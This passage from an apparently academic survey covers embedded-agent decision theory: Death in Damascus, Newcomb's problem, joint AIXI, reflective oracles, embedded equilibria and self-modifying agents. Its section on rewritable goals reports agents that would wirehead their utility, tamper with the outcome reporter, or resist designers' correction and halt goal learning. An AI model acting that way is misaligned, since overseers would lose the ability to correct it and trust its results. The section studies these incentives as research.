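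*Heart of DARCness* (Liu and Price, 2019) uses the example of a guest at breakfast to explain what is unusual about the agent's position. The owner asks whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order it. He can answer the second question only by deciding, so it just repeats the first. If she asks about tomorrow, he can consult his habits. Liu and Price take this idea from Richard Moran, who argued that people normally learn what they think about a question by making up their minds about it, rather than by studying themselves. On this view, the phone may forecast that the guest will order toast, but the forecast is not his own because the phone is not responsible for his decision.

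They also defend the gaps that worry Hájek. Miss Marple was 75% confident that the butler did it, but at lunch she found new evidence, and she is now pacing the garden, thinking it over. It would be misleading to say she is still 75% confident, and she has not yet reached a new figure. Any reasoner that needs time to think will have gaps of this kind.

Liu and Price conclude that the disagreement is largely about words. Joyce counts a half-formed intention as a kind of belief, and Ramsey would not. Whether an agent has act probabilities can also depend on where the modeller draws the agent's boundary. If a program has a component that forecasts its choices, the program has act probabilities when the modeller counts that component as part of the agent, and may lack them otherwise. Levi's side can still say that a forecast of an act is not itself a reason for the act, while the other side can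 say that an agent can coherently have such a forecast and that some decisions depend on it.

### Death in Damascus

One such decision is *Death in Damascus*, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced in 1978 (Armendt 2019, *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*). A man in Damascus can stay there or travel to Aleppo. Death has predicted where he will go and is waiting in that city. The prediction is right with probability 0.9, whichever city he chooses. Surviving is worth 10 to him and dying 0, and travelling reduces either value by 1.

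Under EDT, he should stay. If he goes to Aleppo, he has a 10% chance of surviving, so the trip is worth 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0, while staying is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1.

A man who follows CDT needs to know how likely Death is to be in each city already, and this depends on what he expects himself to do. If *p* is his probability of choosing Aleppo, the probability that Death is in Aleppo is 0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) = 0.1 + 0.8*p*. The values of the two acts are therefore

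$$\text{Aleppo: } 10(0.9-0.8p)-1 = 8-8p \qquad\qquad \text{Damascus: } 10(0.1+0.8p) = 1+8p$$

If he is sure that he will stay, Aleppo is worth 8 and Damascus 1, so he should leave. If he is sure that he will leave, Aleppo is worth 0 and Damascus 9, so he should stay. Spohn's claim that act probabilities play no part in deciding is false here. The man can't value either city without a probability for where Death is, and that probability fixes *p*. He avoids the fallacy Joyce describes because he uses *p* only as evidence of where Death is.

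Brian Skyrms, who published a problem of the same form in 1982, proposed treating deliberation as a process that takes time, and developed the idea in *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990). The agent calculates the value of each act from its current probabilities, becomes somewhat more inclined towards the better act, and then calculates again. In a simple version, *p* changes in each round by a fixed multiple, *k*, of the difference in value:

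$$p_{n+1} = p_n + k\,[(8-8p_n)-(1+8p_n)] = p_n + k\,(7-16p_n)$$

This is a dynamical system whose state is the agent's probability for its own act. If *k* is 0.03 and the man starts at *p* = 0.2, Aleppo is worth 3.8 more, so *p* rises by 0.114 to 0.314, then to 0.373 in the next round. It settles at 7/16, or about 0.44, where both cities are worth 4.5.

Each round multiplies the distance from 7/16 by 1 − 16*k*, which is 0.52 in this case. The resting point is therefore an attractor, and its basin includes every starting probability. With *k* between 1/16 and 1/8, the man overshoots in each round but still settles. At exactly 1/8, he goes from 0.2 to 0.675, then back to 0.2, and so on forever. With a larger *k*, the swings grow until they reach 0 or 1, and they never stop. (If he happens to start exactly at 7/16, he stays there whatever *k* is.)

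The step size *k* describes how the man thinks, not what he believes or wants, so two people with the same beliefs and desires can differ in whether they ever finish deliberating. Treating time as continuous removes the overshooting, but a program that revises its probabilities in separate rounds can still overshoot repeatedly and never finish.

Skyrms also used the process to connect decision theory with game theory. Decision theorists tell an agent to maximise expected utility, whereas game theorists look for an *equilibrium*, a set of choices that suit each other. Hájek explains that, in Skyrms's account, different kinds of equilibrium correspond to different ways the players' deliberation can be stable.

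### Leaving the resting point

At *p* = 7/16 the man still has to end up in one city. In a 2008 paper, Frank Arntzenius calls the man's state a *mixed decision*. To decide on Aleppo with probability 7/16 is to assign that probability to going there when rational deliberation ends. But this doesn't settle which city he goes to. If he becomes sure that he is leaving, *p* rises to 1, and staying becomes better by 9. So acting on either option moves him away from the only state in which CDT permits both.

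Joyce answered in a 2012 paper that an agent can rationally do something it knows it will regret. CDT requires the agent first to take account of all its evidence about what each act would cause, and then to choose an act with the highest value. Since the two cities tie at the resting point, the man may pick either. But this lets him act only if he doesn't treat his own pick as new evidence and start deliberating again.

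Armendt allows an agent to stop deliberating earlier if continuing would take too long or have other drawbacks. The result can then depend on where the agent started. With *k* at 0.03, a man who starts with a probability of 0.2 of going to Aleppo and stops after one round values Aleppo at 5.5 and Damascus at 3.5, so he leaves. If he starts at 0.6, one round takes him to 0.522, where Damascus is worth 5.2 and Aleppo 3.8, so he stays. Both times he ends up in the city he was initially less inclined to choose.

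Hansson (2017), in *Uncertainty and Control*, distinguishes uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge from uncertainty that comes from not yet having made a choice one has the power to make. In the Death in Damascus problem, the man's uncertainty about his own act is of the second kind, but he uses it to estimate where Death is, which he doesn't know. He can end his indecision whenever he likes, and his estimate will change when he does.

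The value of 4.5 is also misleading. It would be accurate if the man's final pick were independent of where Death is waiting. But Death is right 90% of the time both about people who go to Aleppo and about people who stay. If many people reached this resting point and 7/16 of them went to Aleppo, they would average only 9/16, or about 0.56. A defender of CDT can reply, as in Newcomb's problem, that this average doesn't show what one person's act would cause.

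### Tickles and Newcomb's problem

Deliberation can also change what EDT recommends. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) explains how Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey extended the tickle defence in the 1980s from cases like the kitten to Newcomb's problem. Eells assumed that whatever feature of the agent the predictor relies on influences a rational agent's choice only through the agent's beliefs and desires. So once the agent knows its own beliefs and desires, which Eells called a *metatickle*, it learns nothing more about the opaque box from its act. Taking both boxes is then worth $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one, so EDT recommends taking both, as CDT does.

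Let *g* be the probability that the million is there if the agent takes one box, minus the probability that it is there if the agent takes both. By EDT, taking one box is better by

$$\$1{,}000{,}000 \times g - \$1{,}000$$

EDT therefore favours one box whenever *g* is greater than 0.001. If the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, *g* is 0.8.

Skyrms showed that self-knowledge may not be enough to change the agent's mind. He assumed that *g* shrinks smoothly to zero as the agent becomes certain of either act. Let *x* be the probability of taking both boxes, and suppose that *g* = 3.2*x*(1 − *x*), which is 0.8 when the agent is evenly split. The agent then becomes more and more sure that it will take one box, until *x* is about 0.0003 and *g* has fallen to 0.001. If *x* fell any further, both boxes would look better and *x* would rise again, so the agent stays 99.97% sure of taking one box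 and never becomes certain. It becomes certain of taking both only if it starts out more than 99.97% sure of doing so.

Eells responded by adding an urgency to decide, which pushes the agent out of indecision. Huttegger objects that this adds preferences that are not part of EDT, and so replaces the theory instead of defending it. He changes Skyrms's other assumption. In Skyrms's model, the agent's self-knowledge is complete only when it is certain what it will do, but an agent could know everything about its beliefs and desires and still be undecided. Huttegger therefore lets *g* change separately from *x*, under two rules:

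- The agent becomes more inclined towards whichever act EDT currently values more highly.
- The two probabilities that make up *g* move towards each other, and stay equal once they meet.

Suppose each round of thought halves *g*, starting from 0.8. For nine rounds *g* stays above 0.001, and the agent becomes more confident that it will take one box. After the tenth round *g* is about 0.0008, and taking both boxes is better by about $220. From then on *x* rises, and the agent ends up certain that it will take both. Huttegger argues that any smooth process following these two rules will end this way, except from some special starting points at the edges.

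The second rule assumes much of what is at issue, because EDT and CDT agree in Newcomb's problem as soon as *g* reaches zero. Huttegger shows that deliberation reaches that point without getting stuck in the state of indecision that Skyrms found. He adds that *g* only has to fall far enough for the agent to change direction. But with these payoffs, the agent must come to treat the predictor as barely better than a coin toss. An agent that stops deliberating too early, or that still suspects even slightly that the predictor knows something more, will take one box.

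Huttegger accepts that EDT and CDT can still disagree if the agent believes that the predictor knows more than the agent does about how the agent decides. He says such an agent does not see itself as acting with *integrity*, because it thinks its choice depends on something besides its beliefs, its desires and the rule it considers correct. The philosopher David Lewis objected that people are often only partly rational in this way, and that decision theory should advise them too. Huttegger replies that he is comparing the best versions of the two theories, and that any normative theory can be too demanding for real people. This is reasonable when comparing ideals, but an embedded agent has good grounds for suspecting hidden influences, because physical causes can change its reasoning without its noticing.

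A predictor that runs an exact copy of the agent raises a different difficulty. The agent may know all its beliefs and desires without having worked out which act they lead to. Until it works this out, its choice remains evidence about what the copy chose, even though no hidden factor influences either of them.

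## Including the agent's own actions in what it predicts

If the world contains an exact copy of the agent, the agent's own choice is evidence about what the copy will do. AIXI cannot use this evidence because its hypotheses do not predict its own actions, so an action never makes one hypothesis more probable than another. The most developed Bayesian attempt to embed the agent replaces these hypotheses with *universes*, which generate the agent's actions as well as its percepts. The agent can then use its own actions as evidence about which universe it is in.

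### One mixture for actions and percepts

Let h be the history so far, a the agent's next action and e the percept that follows. A universe λ gives a probability to each possible action, λ(a | h), and to each possible percept after it, λ(e | h, a). The agent gives each universe on its list a weight w, and its forecasts are weighted averages:

$$\rho(a\mid h)=\sum_{\lambda} w(\lambda\mid h)\,\lambda(a\mid h) \qquad\quad \rho(e\mid h,a)=\sum_{\lambda} w(\lambda\mid h,a)\,\lambda(e\mid h,a)$$

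Alexander Meulemans and colleagues, in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, call ρ(a | h) the agent's *self-model* and ρ(e | h, a) its *environment model*. The weights change by Bayes' rule after every action and again after every percept:

$$w(\lambda\mid h,a)=w(\lambda\mid h)\,\frac{\lambda(a\mid h)}{\rho(a\mid h)} \qquad\quad w(\lambda\mid h,a,e)=w(\lambda\mid h,a)\,\frac{\lambda(e\mid h,a)}{\rho(e\mid h,a)}$$

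AIXI has no equivalent of the update this agent makes after acting. To choose an action, the agent uses its environment model to predict what would follow each one, plans ahead, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. This is the action-evidential rule of Everitt and colleagues, a form of EDT. The rule requires the mixture to give every action nonzero probability, a condition that Meulemans and colleagues call a *grain of uncertainty*. The mixture meets this condition if it includes one universe that produces actions and percepts at random.

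### A twin who may be a stranger

Take the twin dilemma with the same payoffs as before (3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, 5 and 0 when only one defects). The agent gives half its prior weight to the possibility that the other player is a copy, so that a single coin toss settles what both of them do. The other half goes to the possibility that each player's act depends on a separate toss. Each combination of acts is then a small universe:

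| Agent | Other player | Weight from copying | Weight from separate tosses | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 1/4 | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Defects | Defects | 1/4 | 1/8 | 3/8 |

The self-model gives the agent an even chance of cooperating. To evaluate cooperating, the agent discards the two rows in which it defects and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. The other player then cooperates with probability 3/4. The same calculation for defecting gives a probability of 1/4.

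- Cooperate: 0.75 × 3 = 2.25
- Defect: 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 1 = 2

So the agent cooperates, although its act doesn't influence the other player's in any of these universes. An agent that keeps its own act separate from its beliefs about the world starts with the same table, but it adds up the rows and concludes that the other player cooperates with probability one half, whatever it does. It values cooperating at 1.5 and defecting at 3, so it defects.

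If the weight on copying is c, cooperating is worth 1.5 + 1.5c and defecting 3 − 2c, so the agent cooperates when c exceeds 3/7, or about 43%. Suppose the two play many rounds with fresh tosses, and the agent cares only about the present round. Each round in which the players act alike doubles the odds in favour of copying, because separate tosses agree half the time. An agent that starts with c at 30% defects in the first round. If the other player defects too, c rises to 46% and the agent cooperates in the next round. A single mismatch reduces c to zero permanently, because a copying player would never produce one.

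Meulemans and colleagues use the term *functional similarity* for the link between the agent's half of a universe, its policy π, and the rest, the environment ν. They measure it by comparing the weight of the whole universe with the product of the weights its two halves have separately:

$$S(\lambda)=\log_2\frac{w(\lambda)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}$$

In the table, each half has a weight of 1/2. The universe in which both players cooperate has a weight of 3/8 instead of 1/4, so S is about 0.58 bits. For a mismatch, S is −1 bit, and the average over the table is 0.19 bits. S's name is slightly misleading, because a prior that paired agents with their opposites could also produce a positive average. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the agent behaves exactly like a dualistic one if S is zero for every universe on the list.

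Expecting the players to act alike can also speed up learning. A Bayesian's total log loss is at most the negative logarithm of the prior weight on the truth. If both players cooperate, this bound is 1.42 bits with the table's weights, which link the two players, and 2 bits with separate beliefs about each. If they act differently, the bound is 3 bits with the linked beliefs and still 2 bits with the separate ones. Averaged over the agent's own prior, the linked beliefs never predict worse than the separate ones.

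### An environment that repeats the agent's actions

The next step is to include every universe that a program can generate. Wyeth and Hutter study an agent that does this, which they call *joint AIXI*. It applies Solomonoff's mixture to the interleaved series of actions and percepts, then plans with the resulting environment model.

Joint AIXI is harder to compute than any universe on its list, so no universe on the list generates its actions. Realizability therefore fails for its own actions, even when its surroundings are simple. Wyeth and Hutter found no useful guarantee about the actions, so they assumed the worst case, in which an adversary chooses them. They consider a very simple environment in which the agent outputs 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward.

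They prove that, for some series of actions, joint AIXI's environment model never fully learns this rule. The probability it assigns to the whole series of correct rewards shrinks to zero, whereas AIXI's mixture keeps that probability above a fixed positive number. The proof reuses Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane's result on sequences in which every second bit repeats the one before it. AIXI can predict the rewards with a short program that repeats each action it receives. Joint AIXI's model uses programs for whole universes, which must also generate the actions, and no computable universe generates the adversarial series used in the proof.

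Rescaling the mixture's probabilities so that they add up to one at each step works here, as it did for bit sequences. The rescaled mixture learns any deterministic environment whose percepts continue forever, even when an adversary picks the actions. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments that involve chance, but the question is open.

Nobody has shown that joint AIXI fails. It chooses its actions by planning, and may never choose a series that misleads it. But nobody has proved that it learns to act well in ordinary environments either. Wyeth and Hutter also mention a variant that adjusts the weights using only percepts. Its probabilities are always at least a fixed fraction of those in AIXI's mixture, so it must learn the repeating environment. However, its weights no longer respond directly to the agent's own actions.

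### Hypotheses that contain the agent using them

The twin example has the same gap on a smaller scale. With enough weight on copying, the agent cooperates in every round, yet cooperation still has a probability of one half in every universe on its list. The list leaves out the actual universe, in which one player calculates expected rewards from that list. A prior has a *grain of truth* if it gives positive weight to the process that actually occurs, including the behaviour of agents like the one that holds it. A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962 shows that, with probability one, an agent with such a prior makes forecasts of the entire future that converge to the true probabilities, even if the world keeps changing and contains other agents that are learning.

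Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer pointed out in 1993 that the condition is hard to meet. Suppose each of two players has a list of strategies that the other might follow. Player 1's best strategy, given its list, may be missing from player 2's list. Adding it can change player 2's best strategy, which may now be missing from player 1's list, and so on without end. An embedded agent has the same problem even without another player, because changing its prior changes how it acts, which changes the universe that the prior has to include.

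Some small lists of strategies avoid the problem. One such list, for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, contains every strategy that cooperates until a set round and defects from then on, plus the strategy that has no such round. Each of them also defects forever once either player has defected. Whatever weights a player gives to these strategies, its best reply is also on the list. For larger lists, most early results were impossibility proofs.

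Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano avoided them in 2015 with *reflective oracles*. A program can ask such an oracle whether another program, with access to the same oracle, outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. The oracle answers yes if the probability is higher than p and no if it is lower. If the probability equals p, the oracle may answer at random.

The oracle's random answers prevent a contradiction. Consider a program that queries the oracle about whether the program's own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, and if it always answered no, the program would always output 1, so the oracle would be wrong either way. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, which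 is the only case in which the oracle may answer at random. The lamp problem has the same structure, and the agent avoids it because the lamp no longer has access to the exact forecast it is supposed to contradict.

Some programs run forever without producing an output. The oracle divides the missing probability among the possible outputs, so every program on the list gives a complete forecast. A program with the oracle can also compute a mixture of the whole list and the best response to that mixture. The list therefore contains the agents that reason with the list, which gives them a grain of truth.

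*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), by Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein, used these oracles to give the first solution for a large class of strategies, and showed that some of the oracles are limit-computable. It concentrated on games whose rules the players do not know. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), by Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, completed the proof for Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. In a known game that repeats forever, Bayesian players with this list end up playing almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium, where each player's strategy is a best reply to the others' actual strategies.

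The game of matching pennies shows why this is surprising. Two players each show one side of a coin. One wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. A player who could predict the other's choice would use the prediction to win, so in equilibrium both choose at random. But a Bayesian player has a reason to randomise only when both sides have exactly the same expected value, which would normally be a coincidence. Wyeth and colleagues explain that the oracle can make the expected values exactly equal through the probabilities it assigns to programs that never finish.

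When the players do not know the game, a Bayesian agent that plans with the mixture may explore too little. Wyeth and colleagues use *Thompson sampling* instead. The agent picks one hypothesis at random, with probability given by its current weight, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. Players who do this converge to nearly best replies in any computable game, even if they do not know at first that there are other players.

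All these results assume that every player uses the same oracle. Different oracles give different answers about programs that never finish running, and Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to see why independent players would share one. They think the assumption is more reasonable for an agent predicting itself, and perhaps for the parts of one mind or the members of one culture.

### Self-prediction without a shared universe

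In 2023, Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed *Self-AIXI*, an agent that replaces most of AIXI's search through future actions with self-prediction. It has one mixture over environments and another over the policies it might be following. At each step, it takes the action with the highest value, assuming that it will afterwards behave as its mixture over policies predicts.

Under certain assumptions, Self-AIXI's behaviour converges to AIXI's, even though Self-AIXI looks only one step ahead. As its self-model learns, it comes to predict that the agent will also look one step ahead next time, so the two steps together amount to looking two steps ahead. Once the self-model has learned to predict that, the agent is in effect looking three steps ahead, and so on.

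One assumption is that Self-AIXI's own policy is on its list. Catt and colleagues did not show this for any particular list, but Wyeth and colleagues and Meulemans and colleagues independently supplied suitable lists using reflective oracles. Another assumption, which remains troublesome, is roughly that the self-model must not handle the results of an unusual action much worse than those of the agent's normal actions. Meulemans and colleagues show that Solomonoff-style mixtures violate this condition. They avoid the problem for their own agents by letting the planning horizon grow over time.

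Self-AIXI predicts its own actions but keeps its mixture over policies separate from its mixture over environments, so it doesn't treat those actions as evidence about the world. In the twin example, it would value cooperating at 1.5 and defecting at 3, as a dualistic agent does.

### Where embedded agents settle

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing their own choice while the others' choices stay fixed. Meulemans and colleagues define two alternatives for agents that believe their own actions are linked to those of others.

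In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent follows a best policy according to its own beliefs, including what it would infer from its own actions, and its forecasts match what happens. Suppose each twin is certain that both will cooperate. To calculate the value of defecting, a twin needs a belief about what would happen if it defected, an event to which it gives probability zero. Meulemans and colleagues derive this belief by starting with probability 1 − ε on mutual cooperation and ε on mutual defection, then letting ε shrink to zero. However small ε is, an agent that supposes it defects must conclude that the other defects too. Cooperating is then worth 3 and defecting 1, so both twins cooperate, and nothing they see contradicts their beliefs. Mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium, because a player who defected while the other's action stayed fixed would get 5.

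An *embedded equilibrium* requires all agents to judge untaken actions by one shared probability distribution over the universes possible in the situation, rather than by their individual beliefs. The distribution might reflect, for example, that the players are relatives or that a designer has put the same program in both positions. Every embedded equilibrium is also a subjective equilibrium, but the reverse does not hold.

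The main convergence theorem concerns an infinitely repeated game in which every agent sees all past moves and knows its own payoffs. Each agent must follow a best policy for its mixture, and each mixture must have a grain of truth and a grain of uncertainty. Then, for any ε > 0, there is a time after which, with probability greater than 1 − ε, the agents are in a subjective embedded equilibrium, except that their forecasts may be off by up to ε. If all the agents start with the same mixture, they also come close to playing an embedded equilibrium.

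The theorem does not settle whether they cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues give an example with slightly different payoffs: 2 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 3 and 0 when only one defects. Two agents run the same program but do not know it, and each cares only about the current round. Each gives probability α to the other being a copy. Otherwise, it assumes that the other's policy is a separate draw from the same list as its own. If mₖ is the prior probability that a policy on the list defects for k rounds against a defector, the odds of a copy after k rounds of mutual defection are

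$$\alpha : (1-\alpha)\,m_k$$

With these payoffs, an agent cooperates once the odds are better than even. If α is 0.2, both agents defect until mₖ falls below 0.25 and cooperate from then on. If the prior gives a weight of 0.1 to policies that always defect in return, mₖ never falls below 0.1, and the agents eventually cooperate only if α is greater than 1/11. Otherwise they defect forever, which is also a subjective embedded equilibrium. Two groups of equally rational agents with different priors can therefore end up with very different rewards.

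In a more general setting, where agents may observe different things and must learn what rewards their actions bring, the subjective kind of equilibrium rules out almost nothing. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any set of deterministic policies, however bad, belongs to some subjective embedded equilibrium. An agent need only believe that deviating from its policy would be disastrous. Because it never deviates, it never finds out that it was wrong. The corresponding equilibrium concept for dualistic agents has the same weakness.

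The difference between embedded and dualistic agents is also less sharp in that setting. A dualistic agent can assign probability to an environment that copies its actions, and then it cooperates with its twin and gets the same reward as an embedded agent. It wrongly believes that its action causes the other player to cooperate. The case for modelling universes therefore depends largely on which prior beliefs are reasonable.

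### Are copies simpler than strangers?

Meulemans and colleagues argue that preferring simple hypotheses gives more weight to universes with similar agents. If a program for one player takes 1,000 bits, describing a universe with two copies of that player takes little more than 1,000, because the description can reuse the program. Describing a universe with two unrelated players of that complexity takes about 2,000. Under Solomonoff's weighting, the universe with two copies therefore gets about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times the weight. They prove that this kind of prior always links the agent's policy to its environment to some degree, so the average functional similarity is greater than zero.

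The agent still may not cooperate, because its choice depends on the combined weight of all possible strangers, not just on how a copy compares with one particular stranger. There can be as many as 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs of that length, enough to offset nearly all of the copy's advantage. The odds then depend roughly on the difference in length between the instructions "use the same program again" and "read another program". If specifying a copy takes two more bits, copying starts with odds of about 1 to 4, or a weight of 20%, which is below the 3/7 needed for cooperation in the twin dilemma. If a stranger's acts would match the agent's half the time, two matching rounds would raise the weight to 50%, and the agent would begin to cooperate. A simplicity prior therefore makes it easy to discover a twin, but it may not be enough for cooperation in a single round.

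A prior of this kind also needs a grain of truth, which joint AIXI lacks. Meulemans and colleagues supply it either by extending reflective oracles to universes or by introducing the *reflective universal inductor*, a mixture over programs that can consult the mixture's own predictions. The inductor leaves out the probability of programs that never finish, whereas a reflective oracle would distribute that probability arbitrarily. The tradeoff is that every agent using the inductor must have the same prior and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

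### What this kind of embedding leaves out

No ordinary program can run any of these agents exactly. Wyeth and Hutter regard the version of AIXI with a reflective oracle as an excellent approach to embeddedness, partly because some reflective oracles are limit-computable, so a program could approximate the agent. They say its one serious limitation is that it assumes unbounded computation. An agent with unbounded computation would gain nothing from thinking faster, and they say it is unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to itself.

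The boundary between agent and environment also stays where the modeller put it. Every universe produces one action, then one percept, each from a list fixed in advance. The card player's blush is on neither list, so it can enter her model only through what the other players do next. In 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring dropped the fixed action and percept channels and represented the agent as a set of bits inside the universe's computation.

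The cooperative results also depend on EDT. Meulemans and colleagues chose it because it allows similar agents to cooperate, and because current AI models also estimate conditional probabilities rather than the effects of interventions. If the agent skips the update after its own action, it follows CDT and defects against its twin. But the update also brings EDT's problems. For example, an agent that considers one universe with the parasite and one without will not pet the kitten. More experience may not help, because an agent that never pets kittens can predict its life perfectly and still be wrong about what petting one would be evidence of. Meulemans and colleagues do not pursue FDT, which they consider hard to formalise for an agent that acts many times.

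An agent that plans its whole future replaces its self-model's forecasts of its own actions with whatever policy it is considering. Suppose it has seen that it drives badly after three glasses of wine. Its self-model can predict the bad driving, but the agent plans the evening as if it will carry out each later action as intended, so it may plan to drive home. An agent that plans only its next action and uses its self-model to predict the rest can foresee the problem and hand over its keys before it starts drinking.

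## Allowing for change in the agent's own parts

A driver who hands over her keys before she starts drinking is planning for a change in her own brain. A decision-theoretic model can allow for such changes crudely, by adding an outcome in which the agent stops working as designed. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, value an action with a formula of this kind:

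$$EU = P(*)\,U_* + \sum_{o} P(o)\,U(o,\pi(o))$$

P(o) is the probability that the agent next observes o, and U(o, π(o)) is the expected utility of its planned response. P(\*) is the probability that the boundary between agent and environment breaks down, so that the agent no longer responds as planned, and U\* is the expected utility if that happens. All four depend on the action. Suppose a robot can make a delivery by a short route through a furnace room, where the heat has a 20% chance of ruining its processor, or by a longer, safe route. A delivery has utility 10 by the short route and 9 by the longer one. If the utility is 0 when the processor is ruined, the short route has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the robot should take the longer one.

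This treats everything that might go wrong inside the robot as a single kind of failure. But an overheated robot might stop, or carry on and deliver parcels to the wrong rooms. To work out what a damaged agent does next, the modeller has to include the agent's program in the state of the world.

### The environment runs the agent

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, get there in stages. They start with an agent that chooses, along with each action, the program it will run at the next step. They then let the agent only propose a program, while the environment determines which one it actually gets, since an engineer may install an update or a fault may flip a few bits. An ideal computer outside the world still runs the program, however long that takes. In their final model the environment runs it too, and the agent is just some of the environment's bits:

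$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1\in\Pi^{\tilde l}} V(\pi_1)$$

$$V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t\in\Pi}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

- πₜ is everything in the agent's memory at step t, both program and data. The series π with subscript <t covers the steps before t, and the series with subscript 1:t also includes step t.
- Π is the set of all possible memory contents. Adding the superscript l̃ restricts it to contents of at most l̃ bits.
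- ρ is the probability that the environment produces the contents πₜ, given the earlier ones.
- u is a utility between 0 and 1, and γₜ is the weight of step t. The weights add up to 1.
- V is the expected weighted utility from that point on, and π\* is the best starting program.

Without the length limit, the best starting program might be infinitely long. The limit applies only to the first step, and afterwards the agent can grow as far as the environment lets it. The model needs no limit on computing time, because the environment already determines how much computation the agent gets.

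AIXI's formula takes a maximum over every future action, whereas Orseau and Ring's takes a single maximum, over starting programs. From then on, ρ produces everything, including what looks like the agent's decisions. Orseau and Ring accept that, in this model, only whoever writes the first program makes a genuine choice, and they add that the programmers are part of the environment too.

One of their examples is a square of cells in the Game of Life containing a particular pattern, the agent's "heart". The utility u is 1 while the heart survives, and gliders arriving from outside can destroy it. If a glider destroys a passive agent's heart with probability 1/100 at each step, the heart lasts 100 steps on average, and dodging nine gliders out of ten raises that average to 1,000. The agent's program doesn't have to represent u, because the formula uses u only to rank starting programs.

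An agent in this model can die. It can also predict that people will give it new sensors, or act to improve the hardware it runs on, which AIXI cannot do even in principle. But an environment that contains the agent's code can also base rewards on that code. For every agent, some environment gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1, so no agent can do as well as all the others in every environment, even in the long run.

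The boundary between agent and environment is also less clear than the notation implies. Once the program starts running, the agent may drift away from its original cells or mix with its surroundings. Orseau and Ring therefore say that πₜ can be read as whatever part of the environment the utility function depends on, which could be all of it. They leave open which part of the computation is the agent.

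Wyeth and Hutter say the model seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. I think they are right. Given ρ and u, the formula ranks starting programs, but we can't tell from it whether the best one learns, plans or has beliefs. If u rewarded staying in one place, the best program might do nothing. Orseau and Ring themselves say that we know far too little about ρ, which stands for the universe we live in. Their formula is a standard for judging designs, but a designer still has to work out how an agent should reason about changes to itself.

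### A goal the agent can rewrite

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, keep the usual actions and percepts, but let each action also set the agent's next policy or its next utility function. They compare three ways of valuing the future:

- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that step.
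- An *ignorant* agent scores the future by its present utility function, and assumes that it will go on acting as it does now whatever it changes.
- A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, but predicts what it will actually do after the change.

Suppose the agent's present goal gives 10 for a day of real work and 0 for a day of idleness. Tonight it can rewrite the goal so that idleness gives 100 and work gives 0. If it keeps the old goal, it will work tomorrow, and if it adopts the new one, it will be idle. The three agents value their options as follows:

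| Agent | Keep the goal | Rewrite it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hedonistic | 10 | 100 |
| Ignorant | 10 | 10 |
| Realistic | 10 | 0 |

The hedonistic agent rewrites its goal, and Everitt and colleagues prove that adopting a goal that gives everything the maximum score is always optimal for it. In their example, an agent playing chess through a text interface finds a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens. After that it has no reason to win, and in the worst case it cares only about surviving to keep the score.

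The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it may rewrite its goal by accident. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) prevents this by requiring a strict gain before any self-modification, and proves that an agent with this rule will not change its goal. Everitt and colleagues prove a stronger result for realistic agents, regardless of how they break ties. If a realistic agent changes its policy, the new policy will serve the original goal as well as the old one would have, at least in the situations the agent reaches. The agent may still make harmless changes, such as adopting a goal that gives 100 for work instead of 10.

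The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do, and that the percepts and utility don't depend on the modification itself. The second assumption excludes bribes. If someone promised to do two days' work in return for the rewrite, a realistic agent would value the rewrite at 20 and accept. The theorem also doesn't rule out the chess player tampering with the program that reports who won, and it doesn't cover people or accidents changing the agent from outside.

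Everitt and colleagues admit that their claim that realistic agents do well by their original goal is nearly a tautology. That goal may be wrong, and a realistic agent will resist designers who try to correct it. If its goal is supposed to change as it learns, the agent has an incentive to stop the learning. It may also switch off exploration that lowers its expected utility.

The model also can't include every conceivable change the agent might make. A policy assigns an action to each history, so with n actions and two histories there are n² policies. That is too many for each policy to have its own action that selects it.

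### The Löbian obstacle

A realistic agent has to predict what its changed self will do. If the changed self is much better at thinking, the agent can't work out each of that self's decisions in advance, so it needs a general reason to trust them. Demski and Garrabrant call this problem *Vingean reflection*.

Fallenstein and Soares study an agent with a safe default action, such as doing nothing, and a component that suggests alternatives. The agent follows a suggestion only if it comes with a proof that the suggested action is at least as good as the default. Suppose the suggestion is to install a successor that works in the same way but has a better source of suggestions. The agent would like to reason as follows:

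1. The successor will depart from its default only if it has a proof that the alternative is at least as good.
2. Whatever the successor can prove is true.
3. So the successor will do at least as well as its default.
4. That default is at least as good as the agent's own, so installing the successor is safe.

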